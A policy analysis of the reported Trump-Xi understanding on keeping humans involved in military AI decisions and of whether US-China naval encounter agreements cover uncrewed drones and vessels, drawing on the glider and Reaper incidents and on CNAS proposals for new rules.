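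### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The broadest statement about military AI came after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent, who had travelled with Trump, described an understanding in a CNBC interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed always to keep people "involved in any military decisions that SI makes". They had also agreed, he said, that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

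Neither a White House text of this understanding nor a Chinese confirmation of it seems to be public. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a broad label for the whole relationship. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi's remark fits Bessent's account, but he had used much the same language in September, before anyone had reported a pledge about military operations.

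Bessent's account may well be accurate. He called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements, and Beijing is not known to have publicly disputed it. But the Lima pledge appeared in both governments' summaries, so either government could quote the other's words. An American diplomat who complained of a breach of the Shenzhen understanding could cite only Bessent's recollection.

The first of his two formulas covers any military decision but requires only that a person be involved. The second is stricter, since it rules out autonomy, but it covers only major actions. Later in the interview he gave a third version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is the weakest of the three, because it covers only major operations and requires only that a person be involved.

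The formulas could be compatible if they describe two levels of control, with people taking part in every decision and keeping full control of the biggest ones. He may also have been speaking loosely. Without a text, there is no way to tell which version the presidents accepted, or whether they accepted any of them in those words.

### A drone in a minor clash

A US surveillance drone steered by its own software could be flying off the Chinese coast when a Chinese fighter comes alongside. If the drone turned sharply and the fighter had to swerve, nobody would call that turn a major military action, so Bessent's second and third formulas wouldn't apply.

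The first pledge might apply, if a turn is a "military decision", but whether the drone complied depends on what "involved" means. A person could be involved by approving each manoeuvre, by watching and being able to take over, or just by planning the flight that morning. If a person must approve each manoeuvre, the drone broke the pledge, and so does almost every craft that steers itself. Waiting for approval over a slow satellite link could also make a collision more likely. If planning the flight is enough, the drone complied, as would almost any craft that a person sends out.

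Suppose an uncrewed American vessel carries one of the operator-supervised guns that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. A Chinese drone boat comes close and the gun sinks it. Firing is plainly a military decision. The operator was watching and could have stopped the gun from firing, so a person was involved in a fairly strong sense. If the radio link had failed and the gun had fired anyway, the only human involvement would have been the earlier decision to arm the vessel and send it there.

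The ban on autonomy in major actions would probably not cover the shot in either case, because it destroyed one boat with nobody on board. But a Chinese frigate might fire back, and by evening the two navies might be fighting a battle that everyone would call major. Whether an action is major depends partly on how the other side responds, which neither the operator nor the software can predict with certainty when the gun fires.

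Washington probably reads "involved" loosely enough to allow existing American practice. A pledge that a person must approve every shot would forbid autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 permits, and the Trump administration has not announced any change to the directive as a result of Shenzhen. China has not publicly indicated what it thinks the word means.

### The argument over the value of such pledges

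Lonergan argues that people should judge the new arrangements as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. She concedes that the dialogue and the incident channel lack enforcement and verification and will not restrain either country's AI. They are meant to make each government more transparent to the other and to lower the risk of accidental escalation. Both governments have reason to want this, and she quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts.

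The Brookings analysis also suggests that limited understandings are possible, but recommends that the two governments first settle practical matters, including who attends and how the talks relate to American controls on chip exports. One Chinese expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow topics, such as joint exercises on AI risks and channels for reporting incidents. She worries that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack.

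The Lima statement is probably the best evidence for this view. It was short, it dealt only with the decision to use nuclear weapons, and two rivals that agreed on little else were both willing to publish it. Such a promise can become useful later, when a general or a contractor proposes a faster system and an official needs a reason to refuse. That holds even if, as a sceptic could argue, the statement required no concession at the time because neither government had shown any wish to let software launch nuclear weapons.

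The Shenzhen understanding is harder to defend on these grounds because it is much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The incident channel has a similar weakness. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

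Verification is a deeper problem. Confidence-building measures can work without inspectors when each side can see what the other does. Under the 1972 agreement, for example, a Soviet captain could see whether an American gun was pointing at his ship. But a drone that turns under its own control looks the same from outside as one that turns on a pilot's command. The military that owns the drone keeps the records that would show which happened, and neither country has offered to share such records.

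A pledge of human involvement could also make one kind of accident more dangerous. Suppose a software fault makes a Chinese drone fire on an American vessel. If Washington believes that people are involved in every decision to fire, it has more reason to conclude that someone ordered the shot. Beijing could correct this by saying that no one did, but it would then be admitting that it had broken its pledge. The pledge would be safer if each government could report a malfunction without conceding a breach, but Bessent's account includes no such provision.

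## Has Washington sought rules for uncrewed encounters?

A pledge to keep people involved in military decisions doesn't determine how close a drone boat may come to a frigate. The encounter agreements of 1972, 2014 and 2015 might, but they deal mainly with crewed ships and piloted aircraft. Whether new rules are needed therefore depends partly on whether the old ones already cover uncrewed craft.

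### Whether a craft without a crew counts

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement clearly excludes aerial drones, because its first article defines aircraft as "military manned" craft. The same article defines a ship as either a warship "manned by a crew" or a naval auxiliary, meaning a support vessel such as a tanker. The definition of auxiliaries doesn't mention a crew.

CUES, the voluntary encounter code that 21 navies endorsed in 2014, explicitly includes drones. Its text, which a Japanese blogger posted with a translation as *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), lists helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and "unmanned aerial system or vehicles" as "naval aircraft". The American and Chinese navies have both endorsed the code.

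The rules are harder to apply to uncrewed ships. CUES covers warships, naval auxiliaries and submarines, but it leaves the definition of "warship" to international law, which usually requires a crew. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) uses the standard wording, under which a commissioned officer commands the ship and it is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An auxiliary need only be a vessel that the armed forces own or exclusively control and use for non-commercial government service.

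The 2014 memorandum between the US and Chinese defence ministries defines a "military vessel" by citing the paragraph of CUES that lists the three kinds of ship and Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which contains the crew requirement, according to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* by Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation that funded research on the subject. The 2015 air annex is vaguer about drones. The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Military Aircraft?* (2015) reports that a Chinese defence ministry spokesman described the annex as rules for "the pilots", but a drone may have a pilot on the ground or none at all.

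Shugart (2024), a retired US Navy submarine officer, concludes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that both the memorandum and CUES exclude uncrewed warships. He also notes that the memorandum advises commanders not to shine lights at a bridge or lasers at people, but does not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. He adds that an uncrewed vessel may lack the equipment to talk on the usual radio frequencies. He considers the air annex ambiguous for drones and finds little guidance in it on what two of them should do when they meet.

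The opposite reading relies on broader definitions. The international collision regulations define a vessel as "every description of watercraft" usable for transport on water, with or without a crew. The preamble of the US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) records that they apply to all vessels flagged by either country, including naval ships. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, note that the US Navy's 2022 legal handbook describes uncrewed systems as able to "operate independently as a ship". Washington could call an uncrewed patrol boat a naval auxiliary, and CUES and the memorandum would then arguably cover it without amendment.

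That argument is good for an unarmed survey boat, which does an auxiliary's work, but weaker for an armed drone boat that replaces a warship. In either case it helps only if the other navy agrees, because neither text provides a court to settle the point. The collision regulations are the safest shared basis for surface craft, but they do not ban mock attacks.

### The glider and the Reaper

On 15 December 2016 the crew of USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. Gliders are small uncrewed craft that measure the temperature and saltiness of the sea. A Chinese navy ship launched a boat, took one of the gliders and ignored the Americans' radio calls to return it. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and examined it for the safety of passing ships. China returned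 the glider five days later.

The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning state property that no other country may seize or search. It also said the seizure fell short of professional standards between navies. These statements demanded that China obey existing law but did not propose a new rule. The 2014 memorandum already contained a rule that fits the case almost exactly. As Shugart notes, it says neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without explicit consent. However, this rule protects the glider only if the glider is a military vessel.

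Analysts did call for new rules that month. Yan Yan, a maritime lawyer at a Chinese government think tank, told Huang that CUES did not cover underwater drones but that its members "can add an appendix" (*China and US ‘need rules’ for underwater drone clashes*). Singapore later took up the idea of an underwater version of the code, as The Diplomat's *Underwater Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* describes.

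In the second incident, on 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. The fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it, and then one struck its propeller. The American operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied that its fighters had touched the drone and said the drone had entered airspace that Russia had restricted because of its war in Ukraine.

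American commanders called the interception unsafe and unprofessional. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin telephoned his Russian counterpart the next day and said publicly that US aircraft would keep flying wherever international law allowed. As in 2016, Washington invoked a general standard of conduct that it believed already applied. It could not easily invoke the Incidents at Sea agreement, its most detailed agreement with Moscow. Shugart writes that the Russian pilots' behaviour would have violated that agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed.

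An amendment deleting the word "manned" would close that gap, though it might not have saved the Reaper. In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a longer report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Shugart doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented the collision, because a state can break such an agreement if it wants to. Still, the amendment would have given American officials a specific breach to raise at the agreement's annual review.

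### The official record

The United States would most naturally raise a proposal with China at the MMCA, the forum in which the two militaries review encounters. Its working group met in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) says in its short account that the forum is for operators trying to reduce unsafe and unprofessional encounters, and that the US Coast Guard attended alongside the Navy and Air Force commands. The Chinese military, in a statement carried by CGTN, adds that the two sides evaluated how they had carried out the 2014 rules over the past year, and objects to "close-in reconnaissance".

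Neither account mentions uncrewed craft, so neither is public evidence that the Americans raised the subject. The omission is only weak evidence that nobody did, because the militaries keep the details of these meetings confidential and a review of the year's incidents could well have included one with a drone.

The two governments could agree on rules for uncrewed encounters without a new treaty. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015) lets them change its annexes or add new ones by mutual consent, which is how they added the rules for aircraft. Yet Shugart, who reviewed these agreements for gaps, mentions no official American attempt to fill them. At a 2023 CNAS workshop attended by serving officials from the Defense and State Departments, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures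 for uncrewed craft that day than in all the time before. The Founders Pledge author who reports the remark thought it was true.

The Pentagon is preparing to field many more of these craft. In 2023 its Replicator programme set out to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. A memo of 30 November 2026, which Vincent obtained, describes the mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command as quickly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no legislation passes. The milestones in Vincent's report cover personnel, legal authorities and the choice of commander, but not conduct near rival forces.

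### Proposals from outside government

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out confidence-building measures for military AI in a paper for CNAS (2021), including an international autonomous incidents agreement. It would cover military craft that steer or fight by themselves and was modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Horowitz joined the Pentagon the following year and worked on both the revised Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration. Neither document included the proposed incidents agreement.

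Founders Pledge then gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible, and advised another fund to give the same amount. Shugart's resulting report covers all uncrewed craft, whether remotely piloted or autonomous, because the difference lies in software that a rival cannot inspect from a distance. For the same reason, Shugart favours rules about what other crews can observe, such as position, speed, lights and radio broadcasts.

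Shugart recommends three steps, each building on the one before:

1. The United States declares that its own uncrewed craft will follow CUES and the 2014 and 2015 texts, ideally alongside allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It keeps the right to suspend the declaration at any time.
2. Washington and Beijing make small amendments, through their existing maritime talks, that extend those texts to uncrewed craft. Either side can suspend these too.
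3. The two governments negotiate a fuller agreement. It would set radio frequencies on which uncrewed craft can communicate with crewed ones, ban the blinding of their navigation sensors and control links, and require uncrewed aircraft to fly in ways that minimise hazards to others. It would also ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Apart from that ban, either side could exempt its craft for as long as it needed.

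The summary that CNAS (2024) published with the report includes two more proposals: a way to signal that an uncrewed craft is out of control, and areas where uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed. Shugart doesn't expect either country to accept permanent areas, so he suggests that they announce such areas when tensions rise.

CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested the ideas in a wargame set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, and the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft. The players worked in groups, each with a different set of confidence-building measures already in place. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the players concluded that the United States should adopt the measures even if China refused them or agreed and then broke them. Shugart also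 warned that both sides might set the measures aside in a full crisis.

One game with invited experts can't establish how real governments would behave. This one also began close to war, when safety rules have the least influence. It therefore provides little evidence on whether the measures would prevent collisions on ordinary patrols, which is their main purpose.

### The case for and against

Shugart worries most that an accident could start a war. In a missile battle at sea, the side that fires first has a large advantage, so a captain who mistakes a collision for an attack has reason to shoot quickly. CNAS concedes that few major wars have begun by accident, but cites the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, when American forces reported a torpedo attack that apparently never happened and Washington escalated against North Vietnam. An operator who sees a confused encounter only through a drone's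 camera could make a similar mistake.

Losing a machine is less likely to provoke a war than losing a crew, which weakens the case for new rules. Shugart accepts this and thinks uncrewed craft could act as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, because a government can destroy one to show resolve without killing anybody. Neither the glider incident nor the Reaper incident led to fighting. But governments that expect a mild response also have less reason to hold back, and many encounters will involve a crewed ship or aircraft on one side. A Chinese pilot died when his fighter hit an American EP-3 surveillance plane in 2001, and he could just as easily have died if the EP-3 had been a drone.

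The US military has good reasons to protect its freedom to operate. Radio broadcasts and standard lights would expose craft that rely on stealth, especially underwater. China might also use unarmed zones to push American forces away from its coast, as Pedrozo fears it would with a fixed stand-off distance. Shugart's suspension clause addresses many of these concerns, but if either side can leave the rules at any moment, neither can rely on them when they matter most.

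Washington may have a legal reason for caution as well. It already claims that its uncrewed craft have the rights of ships. If American diplomats sought new rules by arguing that the old ones don't apply, Chinese lawyers could cite that argument after the next seizure. Wording an amendment as a clarification would mostly avoid this problem.

China could refuse, since it does not want to make American surveillance safer. Shugart writes that China sees verification as a benefit to the stronger side. It also tends to want trust before it accepts inspections, whereas Western governments hope inspections will create trust. China's interests could change as its uncrewed fleet grows, much as Moscow's did once it had spy ships to protect.

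If China does refuse, the United States could still make the declaration alone. Shugart told Breaking Defense that Washington "likely isn't giving away much", because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. Doing so should reduce accidents even if China's craft behave recklessly, though it wouldn't prevent all of them. The main risk is that predictable craft are easier to harass. CNAS notes that a rival might harass an uncrewed craft to learn how its software or operators respond. Publishing the rules would reveal some of this, though the rival could learn much of it by watching. On balance the declaration seems worth making, since the United States would give up little and could withdraw it.

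### Two vessels on converging courses

Suppose an American and a Chinese uncrewed vessel, both under engine power, are on crossing courses in clear weather in the South China Sea. The Chinese vessel is to the right of the American one, which has just lost its satellite link.

Under the collision regulations, the American vessel must give way because it has the other on its right. It should turn or slow down early enough for the Chinese side to notice. The Chinese vessel should at first hold its course and speed, but it must also act if the American vessel does not give way in time. Both vessels must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Fletcher and colleagues think cameras, radar and a remote operator might meet that requirement, but the American operator can no longer see anything.

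If the American vessel loses its link but its software can steer, it must still follow the regulations. If the software can't steer, they class the vessel as "not under command", and the Chinese vessel must keep clear. The American vessel should then show two red lights at night or two black balls by day. CUES v1.0 repeats those signals for breakdowns and adds at least six short blasts on the whistle. An uncrewed vessel can give these signals only if its designers installed the equipment, and the Chinese vessel's software or operator must be able to recognise them.

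CUES also recommends radio contact in English, normally starting on VHF channel 16, but a Chinese operator could call on that channel and get no answer. If the 2014 memorandum covers both vessels, their commanders should keep a safe distance. If Shugart is right about its definitions, however, it doesn't apply to uncrewed warships.

His proposals would help most with the lack of communication. An agreed loss-of-control signal could show that nobody was directing the American vessel, even if its engine and rudder still worked. Existing breakdown signals don't cover that situation. Agreed frequencies might let American controllers reach the Chinese operator from another ship. A ban on interference would make any Chinese jamming that cut the link a clear breach, whereas CUES only advises the affected side to identify the source and ask it to stop.

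A loss-of-control signal would also reveal that the vessel was helpless, and a Chinese crew might tow it away, calling it a hazard to shipping, as China did when it seized the glider. American negotiators would therefore want the memorandum's rule against boarding and salvage to cover uncrewed vessels before they agreed to the signal.
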